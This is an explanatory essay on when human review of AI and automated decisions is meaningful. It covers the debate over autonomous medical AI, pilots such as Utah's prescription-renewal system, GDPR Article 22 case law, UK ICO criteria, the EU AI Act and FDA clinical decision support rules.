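The main objection to institutional oversight is that tests and audits measure how a system treats people in general. Suppose a benefits system decides 100,000 cases a year and gets 1% of them wrong. An auditor who checks a random sample of 500 will find about five mistakes and can correctly report that the system is about 99% accurate, but nearly all of the 1,000 people who received a wrong decision won't be told about the mistake.

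Rare circumstances are particularly easy to miss. If the system wrongly refuses all 40 claimants who have some unusual combination of illness and part-time work, there is only about an 18% chance that the sample will include any of them. Breaking the results down by age, sex or nationality won't reveal the problem either, because nobody knew to look for that combination. A reviewer who reads all the files would at least see these 40.

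That gives human review an advantage only if the reviewer reads the files. Cigna's doctors technically handled every rejected claim but had no chance of noticing an unusual patient. An audit should therefore be compared with the review that an organisation will actually pay for.

An organisation could instead let people ask for a human decision when they think the system has made a mistake. If 5% of the patients behind Cigna's 300,000 rejections had appealed and a doctor had spent 20 minutes on each appeal, the reviews would have taken 5,000 hours. That is fifty times what the doctors actually spent, but a twentieth of the time needed to spend 20 minutes on every rejection.

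Green is sceptical of relying on such a right, because people can use it only after the decision has harmed them, and many don't know about it or can't manage the process. A patient too ill to argue about a bill of a few hundred dollars will probably pay it. An agency could reduce this problem by having staff contact a random selection of people who didn't appeal, or everyone it knows to be seriously ill. But it would still miss people whose difficulties don't appear in its records.

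## The argument for letting AI decide alone where it performs better

A conscientious reviewer will sometimes replace a system's right answer with a wrong one, which a reviewer who approves everything unread never does. Some critics conclude that once AI is clearly better than people at a task, requiring a person to check its work will harm the people the check is meant to protect.

The fullest statement of this view is about medicine. In August 2026 the journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. The essay disputes the prediction of Robert Wachter, a physician, that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

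Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, invested early in OpenAI. He has also invested in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company run by his son Neal. Both men would probably profit if regulators let AI treat patients without a doctor. One of the essay's main comparisons features an OpenAI model.

### How a careful doctor could make care worse

The essay is about five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, working out possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Its argument runs as follows:

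1. AI already rivals or beats physicians at these tasks, and the gap will probably widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skill.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. Requiring doctors to correct the AI will therefore probably make care worse.

Emanuel said in an interview for *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it become more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. Even a doctor who caught every error would do net harm if they also overturned just over 0.1% of the AI's right answers.

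Doctors may well overturn that many. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay attributes such overrides to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject find this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

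Doctors also have a legal reason to overrule good advice. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, says that a doctor who follows an unusual AI recommendation has violated the standard of care if the patient then does badly. In *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, Littrell (2026) quotes him as expecting this to slow doctors' use of AI.

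The claim that doctors make good AI perform worse is a generalisation from experience. The essay cites Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of 106 experiments and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. That review found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone, which would mean their checking wastes time but isn't dangerous. The essay also cites chess, where by 2017 computers playing alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers. But chess players can see the whole board, whereas a doctor may notice something at the bedside that nobody has told the AI.

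A reviewer who is worse than the AI on average can also help by stepping in only where they are better. Medical Economics reports that a few studies since 2024 found doctors equal to or better than AI, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder and at cases with atypical features. A hospital could send those cases to doctors and let the AI decide the rest. The argument for letting AI decide alone therefore works best for a well-defined group of cases in which the AI is reliably better, and somebody has to define that group correctly.

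### What the comparisons measured

Most of the evidence that AI beats doctors comes from simulated patients or written cases. In one experiment, actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both primary care doctors and AMIE, a Google system, by text chat. Physicians who assessed the consultations rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for the doctors. For reviewing symptoms across the body, the figures were 88% and 35%. Text chat suits a language model, and it prevented the doctors from seeing or examining the patients.

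OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The cases come from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses them for being puzzling, so the results are a poor guide to performance in an ordinary clinic. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as physicians did, at lower cost. But those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, all of which they would have in a hospital.

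There is less evidence from real patients. When researchers gave OpenAI's older o1 model the written records of 76 emergency cases, it gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% for physicians. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients whose doctors adjusted it took more than 56.

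Zeltzer's study of 461 real online visits comes closest to testing whether a doctor improves on the AI. The AI questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to those recommendations then saw the patient and made their own. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, in a reply that appears in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), stress that the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. However, the physicians may have departed from the AI's recommendations because they hadn't read them, not because they disagreed.

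Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists further limits of the research. The patients' complaints were simple, mainly respiratory and urinary, and the physicians who judged the recommendations weren't blinded. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. A clinic that let it work alone would still need a doctor for those cases.

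### Replies from doctors

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that some of the studies were simulations and not blinded experiments. The contrast is a little confused, since researchers can blind simulations with actors, but the complaint about simulations is fair. The cardiologist Eric Topol said that the case for AI outperforming doctors "remains unproven". Emanuel accepts that few studies have taken place in real clinics. He says this is because there are no rules on regulation, liability and payment, which makes it hard for hospitals to try AI on its own.

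In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji says medicine's long experience with quality improvement shows that doing better on a measurable process, such as following a guideline, doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

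The Kenyan result supports Ranji's general point but does little to weaken the JAMA essay, because the AI in Kenya advised clinicians who still made the decisions. Emanuel could reply that the clinicians made poor use of its advice. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign comparable patients to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with an AI, and count how many in each group recovered and how many were harmed.

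Wachter concedes that AI will often beat doctors when somebody gives it a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He doubts that patients could supply those facts themselves, since they often don't know which details matter. In an Oxford study he cites, AI was much worse at diagnosing cases described by laypeople than cases given to it as written summaries. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. One read that a patient had the worst headache of their life and told the AI it was a "bad headache", a mistake a real sufferer would be unlikely to make. This criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to the AMIE experiment, where the patients weren't really ill either.

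In his other objection, Wachter compares doctors to a hotel doorman. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may find out too late that he also hailed taxis and kept an eye on strangers. Doctors do many things besides diagnosing and prescribing, and Wachter thinks patients will keep valuing them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year.

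The AMA also says that care is more than a set of tasks. Whyte told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". At the end of September the AMA and five other physicians' organisations said that doctors examine patients in context and "take responsibility for the care they provide". The AMA represents people whose jobs are at stake, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

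If trials with real patients showed that AI alone led to fewer deaths and complications, the objections about simulations and unmeasured outcomes would be much weaker. The doorman objection would weaken only if the trials also measured things like trust and whether patients kept taking their medicine. But a doctor could comfort a patient, explain the options and notice that she is frightened without a veto over the AI's prescription. Wachter's point is therefore a better argument for keeping doctors than for having them review the AI.

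Showing that AI is more accurate wouldn't refute the claim that a person should be responsible for the decision. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who hold that AI can't accept risk or take responsibility for outcomes, however accurate it becomes. But if a doctor's involvement caused extra deaths, Parsons and Rodman would have to explain why patients should bear that harm.

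### A licence in place of a reviewer

Emanuel and Wachter agree that licensing might replace the reviewer. In spring 2026 they and Alon Bergman, also of the University of Pennsylvania, proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI, which they define as agents that make decisions about care "without per-case clinician review" (Hodges, 2026, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*). They treat the shortage of clinicians and the rise of such systems as one problem. Their proposal builds on earlier work by Eric Bressman, who wants regulators to treat generative AI like a human clinician, with a licence and supervision (Penn LDI, *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*).

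The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates clinical AI as a medical device. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, note that the agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. A chatbot that will discuss any symptom is much harder to test as a device, because its makers can't list everything patients will ask.

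Medical licensing could be a model for deciding which work an AI system may do alone. American doctors take national exams, treat patients under supervision during their training, and get a licence from a state board, which can investigate complaints and suspend the licence. An AI system could sit an exam on cases its developer hasn't seen, then work under supervision before it treats anyone alone. A regulator would license it for particular conditions, monitor its results and withdraw the licence if they got worse.

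Americans haven't settled who that regulator would be. State boards oversee doctors, but the FDA oversees devices. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI much as physicians' skills are assessed. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services at the state level.

A licence would give the developer something to lose when its AI system makes a mistake, which is one of the things now missing. But a developer can replace a model overnight, so the regulator would have to decide which updates require a new exam. Suspending an AI system could also disrupt care far more than suspending a doctor, because a suspended doctor's patients can see someone else, while suspending a widely used system could leave millions without care on the same day. Emanuel himself accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can manage without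 AI during power cuts and cyberattacks.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

In 2018, the FDA allowed an AI system to make a diagnosis on its own for the first time. The system, then called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. No doctor needs to interpret the photographs. The FDA limited the system to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

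In the main trial, with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the system detected about 87% of people with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of those without it. If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would miss about 26 of them and refer about 80 people without it. The specialist would correct the unnecessary referrals, but the 26 might not learn they had the disease until the next year's test. A reviewer could find them only by looking at every photograph, which would defeat much of the purpose of screening in clinics without an eye doctor. The developer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance.

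### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic decides whether to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs. These include vitamins and hay fever tablets, but also blood thinners and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug with potentially dangerous side effects.

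The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the AI system's procedure for renewing prescriptions. The system checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label or pill bottle, and a pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any time. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the AI may ask more questions than many doctors do.

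The contract removes the reviewer in phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one after the AI has issued it. From then on, doctors check a sample of 5–10% each month. The company sends the state monthly reports, and the state can end the pilot at any time for any reason.

Doctronic is "fully responsible" for operating the system, and patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have. A doctor's name may still appear on the prescription, but the state has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber, provided they relied on the AI and didn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. This keeps the named doctor from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it is odd to keep a name on the prescription when it carries so little responsibility.

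Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every prescription renewal. That answered the board's worry about the first phase, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can stop requiring that review. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, and that its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

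About three months into Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refill system, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, and there was no robust evidence yet that patients benefited. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with its recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

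Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, adds that agreement rose to 97% after a second review. If the second review was right, the doctors who first disagreed with the AI were wrong about two-thirds of the time, as Emanuel would predict. But agreement with a doctor doesn't prove that a renewal was safe, and Yesil warns that agreement mainly measures whether the AI followed the protocol.

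The absence of serious incidents is also weak evidence about the AI on its own, because a doctor could stop any bad renewal before it reached the patient. The next phase would be a better test, but even if none of its 1,000 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000.

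## What data protection and AI law count as real human review

In the UK and the EU, an organisation that wants AI to decide without a reviewer, as Utah's pilot is meant to allow, first has to comply with data protection law. This law treats an important decision about someone differently if nobody took a meaningful part in making it. The EU's AI Act will add separate rules on how people must oversee high-risk systems. Under either law, regulators need a way to tell a real review from a token one.

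### Article 22 and the word "solely"

In 1978, France had a rule that stopped courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour, as Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). An EU directive extended the idea beyond the courts in 1995, and that idea became Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

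Article 22 of the GDPR applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing and that decision has a legal or "similarly significant" effect. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

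European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a ban that protects people whether or not they invoke it. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change that reading. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity.

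The organisation must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied. An organisation that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret can't refuse to answer and has to put the claim to a regulator or court.

Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, so a lender could add a token reviewer to avoid justifying an exception and handling challenges to its decisions. The authorities anticipated this and said in their 2017 guidelines that a token review doesn't count. But guidelines don't bind courts, so companies could still argue about how much a reviewer had to do.

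### SCHUFA, Uber and Ola

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA declined to say how it weighted the factors, and argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to people with poor scores. If only the lender's final step counted, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender wouldn't know enough to explain it. After this ruling, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by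 leaving the final step to another company's employee. But the court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and a lender that really weighs other evidence may still fall outside the rule.

Companies that claim to have their own reviewers also have to prove it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court didn't, because Uber hadn't shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. In the Ola case the court also applied Article 22 to automated profiling, including a score for how likely a driver was to commit fraud.

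Uber's largest penalty so far under Article 22 came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 for suspending and deactivating accounts without any human review. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A statement from CNIL, the French regulator, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*.

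Uber built its own system, as Hennis (2026) notes in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, while SCHUFA developed a score for others to use. Both had to answer for the resulting decisions. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 doesn't divide duties between developers and users.

### Britain's switch to permission with safeguards

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Since 5 February 2026, UK organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions by automated means alone. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result.

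An organisation still needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest to base such a decision on sensitive information. It also can't justify the decision as a "recognised legitimate interest", a category of public-interest purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. But an ordinary lender can now refuse loans automatically without showing that automation was necessary or that the applicant agreed to it.

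The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The rules for the police, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* in the Data Protection Act 2018, use the same definition but cover only decisions with adverse effects.

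British organisations now have less reason to employ a token reviewer, because they can lawfully do without one. They still have some reason, because they don't have to provide the safeguards if the review counts as meaningful. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that they have no such duty even when the AI materially influenced the outcome. (He is not the Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.) Someone wrongly turned down after a meaningful review can therefore have fewer specific rights than someone whose case no human reviewed.

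People can sometimes challenge a public body under other law. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the education secretary ordered a council to drop its plan to keep grammar schools because he doubted it could select pupils in time. He lost because he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without the teachers who were refusing to help. Public authorities have since had a duty to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision.

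Samiul Huq argues that when officials rely heavily on an AI recommendation, this duty should extend to whether the system is suitable and reliable. An official who refuses a benefit advance because of a fraud score would then need some idea of how often the score is wrong. That would be useful, but the courts set a low standard and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI.

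### Five criteria for a meaningful review

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, published a draft explanation of the new test on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
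- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. The ICO says occasional spot checks aren't enough, because no human is involved in the decisions nobody checks. An auditor who examines 5% of cases may be very good at finding faults in the system, but the other 95% are still solely automated.

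The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. In one ICO example, a bank's software sets credit limits in real time, and a person looks at a case only if the customer objects. Even a careful review at that stage isn't meaningful involvement in the original decision. People who design the system or enter its data don't count as reviewers either. The ICO also wants organisations to keep a record of how the person took part, which could have helped Uber in the Amsterdam case.

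Institutional oversight therefore can't replace the reviewer under this test, even though it may prevent more mistakes. An agency could test its model thoroughly, audit it every month and offer everyone a quick appeal, and its decisions would still be solely automated. Such decisions are now usually lawful in the UK, but in the EU the agency would still need one of the three exceptions.

The ICO's example of a sufficient review is much less demanding than its list might suggest. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This review is easy because the manager can understand a list of arrival times and ask the employee about them. A recruiter who sees that an applicant scored 41 out of 100 has much less information to review. The ICO recognises that reviewers can find profiling hard to explain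 or challenge, and tells organisations to assess it critically.

These five criteria may still change, although the statutory definition of a solely automated decision already applies. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision-making* (2026), expected the code later in the year.

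### Employers who thought a person was deciding

On the same day as the draft, the ICO published its findings on automated recruitment from talking to more than 30 employers. It spoke to them between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Its main finding was that many employers were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" without realising it.

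Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports ICO evidence suggesting that recruitment tools were often in effect deciding what happened to candidates, with nobody meaningfully involved, even though many employers said the tools only supported human decision-makers. Those employers owed candidates the safeguards but saw no reason to provide them. The ICO didn't measure how common this is across the economy, and 30 employers is a small group. But the problem doesn't seem confined to recruitment, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also found evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

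The ICO now expects employers to tell jobseekers how they use automation and how to challenge a decision or ask for human review. It also wants them to test regularly for bias, with monthly reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that European regulators have chosen automated recruitment for their joint enforcement work in 2027. Employers outside the UK may therefore soon have to show what their recruiters actually do.

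Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that a human in the loop is not enough by itself, and called for stronger rules in the UK GDPR (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). According to Crick's summary, the committee says a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. These are recommendations to the government, not law.

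Protecting reviewers' independence can conflict with giving them enough information. Hiding the fraud score from DWP's caseworkers protects their independence, but the ICO wants reviewers to understand the system's outputs and consider the factors behind the decision, which is difficult if they can't see the score. Reviewers could meet both aims by forming a view from the file before seeing the score, though this would add some time to every case.

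### What the AI Act requires of developers and users

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. It can class systems for hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, among others, as high-risk. Article 14 deals mainly with the provider, the company that develops the system, and Article 26 with the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must let those people understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The extent of the oversight measures required depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

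Article 14 names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output. An on-screen warning might help to meet that requirement, but awareness does little to prevent over-reliance, since, as Green noted, even training doesn't remove the bias.

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This last duty applies even when a person makes the final decision, a situation where UK law has a gap.

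The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each reviewer wrongly accepted 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, 4% would get past both. The real share will probably be higher, because two people who look alike are likely to fool both reviewers. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, and these are some of the most obvious uses of the technology.

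None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and biometrics, now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so some employers may use older software for years without having to comply.

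### One hiring screen under three sets of rules

Suppose a company has warehouses in Leeds and Lille, and each receives 2,000 applications for supervisor jobs. Software from an outside supplier scores every CV without using sensitive information and recommends rejecting 1,800 applicants in each city.

The cheapest option is to send the 1,800 rejections automatically. This is lawful in Leeds if the company provides the four safeguards, but unlawful in Lille unless an exception applies. The company could argue that it needs automation to enter into contracts with the people it hires, and the 2017 guidelines accept that argument for a job with tens of thousands of applicants. The argument is much weaker for 2,000 applicants, whose applications a few recruiters could review.

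The company might instead have a recruiter read 50 of the rejected CVs and then click "reject all". That is a spot check, so under the ICO's draft the other 1,750 decisions in Leeds are still solely automated. A French regulator would probably reach the same conclusion in Lille. The company would be worse off than if it had admitted the software made the decisions, because it would probably not have offered anyone the safeguards.

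Finally, a trained recruiter with the power to invite anyone for interview could review all 1,800 CVs before any rejections go out and record a reason for each decision. At five minutes per CV, this would take 150 hours, or about four working weeks, in each city. This process should meet the ICO's criteria in Leeds and take the Lille decisions outside Article 22.

| What the company does | UK GDPR | EU GDPR | AI Act, from December 2027 |
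|---|---|---|---|
| Software sends all 1,800 rejections | Lawful with safeguards | Unlawful without an exception | Could comply if trained staff monitor the system and can step in |
| Recruiter reads 50 and rejects the rest in bulk | Solely automated for at least 1,750 people, so safeguards apply | Probably unlawful without an exception | Could comply on the same conditions |
| Recruiter reads all 1,800 CVs first | Meaningful involvement, so the special safeguards fall away | Probably outside Article 22 | Should comply if the recruiter has training, authority and support |

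The AI Act column applies only in Lille. The Act is more permissive about the reviewer because Article 14 requires effective oversight of the system but doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop may be enough. The company must still satisfy GDPR Article 22 separately, so the same rejection could comply with the AI Act and break data protection law.

The hardest case is a recruiter who reads every CV and then follows the software 1,795 times out of 1,800. This could count as human review under the ICO's criteria, since the recruiter examined each application and could have changed the result. Under the SCHUFA ruling, an applicant in Lille could argue that the company relies so heavily on the score that the supplier has already made the decision. The company would reply that the recruiter agreed because the software was right. The agreement rate alone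 isn't enough to establish whether the applicant or the company is correct.

### Reviewers who pass without catching anything

Settling that dispute would require knowing whether the recruiter can recognise a mistake, and none of these tests measures that. Suppose 90 of the 1,800 rejected applicants in Leeds were strong candidates whom the software had underrated. One recruiter finds 60 of them. Another has the same training and authority, reads as many CVs and writes a sensible reason each time but finds none, and both could meet the ICO's five criteria.

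The ICO's phrase "actual impact on the outcome" comes closest to a test of performance, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A recruiter who replaced 60 strong candidates with 60 weak ones would still have an impact on the outcome. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee them. Neither rule requires the deployer to check how many errors its own staff catch.

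This omission makes some sense. A legal test has to work for an individual applicant, who can find out whether someone with authority read her CV but can't easily find out what share of errors that person usually catches. Regulators would also have to choose a threshold, and it isn't obvious whether a reviewer who catches a tenth of the mistakes is meaningfully involved. A sincere reading may be enough for someone who values human attention as a matter of dignity, however few errors the reviewer catches.

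But lawmakers also rely on reviewers to prevent wrong decisions, and evidence that a review took place doesn't show that it prevents them. The company could get better evidence by planting known errors among the CVs, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend, though none of the rules above requires this.

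## How medicine, engineering, law and finance define the reviewer

Professions had rules about checking other people's work long before AI. Junior engineers draft plans, paralegals draft briefs, and someone with a licence or a senior title answers for the result. Regulators have mostly applied these older rules to AI. The rules are often more specific than data protection law about who the reviewer must be and what they must do. But they differ on whether the reviewer has to look at each output.

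### Advice that a doctor can check

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Under a 2016 law, however, some software that advises clinicians is not a device, so its maker can sell it without the agency's permission. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions such software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information and support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the clinician "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding how to treat a patient.

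The reviewer can be anyone a state licenses, registers or certifies to provide health care, including a nurse or a pharmacist. Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, however clearly its reasoning is explained, because the exemption depends on having a qualified reviewer.

FDA recommends that the maker tell this reader which patients the software is for, what information it uses, and how it was developed and tested. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. In one of the agency's examples, software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease identifies the practice guidelines it applied, shows how the patient meets their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. A kidney specialist can follow each step and disagree with one.

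Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape regulation, but FDA treats it as a device if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. The agency's reason is automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act quickly. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings, so makers can't always be sure whether their software counts as a device. Still, FDA has recognised that reviewers need enough time to do the job, which the ICO's five criteria for meaningful involvement don't mention.

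The condition applies to the software's design, not the clinician's behaviour, so the software would still be exempt if a doctor accepted every suggestion without reading the explanation. FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the recommendations, but it doesn't ask how many bad recommendations users catch. If a doctor follows bad advice, the state medical board or a malpractice court deals with the doctor.

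This makes the reviewer unusually important, because the doctor's chance to check the software replaces a check by the agency. FDA has also widened the exemption in practice. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a note by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, explains that the version issued three weeks earlier lets more products reach the market without the agency's review. For example, FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor who sees one antibiotic on the screen has less to compare than one who sees a ranked list of four, and may not know that the software considered the others.

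The condition works best for software that applies a published guideline. A language model can also cite a guideline for the doctor to look up, but its recommendation may not be based on that guideline.

### Who may refuse to pay for treatment

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting an AI system, algorithm or other software tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that a patient doesn't need a treatment. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

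The law lets an insurer's staff who aren't doctors approve requests, and its ban on decisions by software covers only denials, delays and modifications. Looser rules for approvals make sense for the patient, since a wrongful refusal can harm their health, while an unnecessary scan mostly costs the insurer money.

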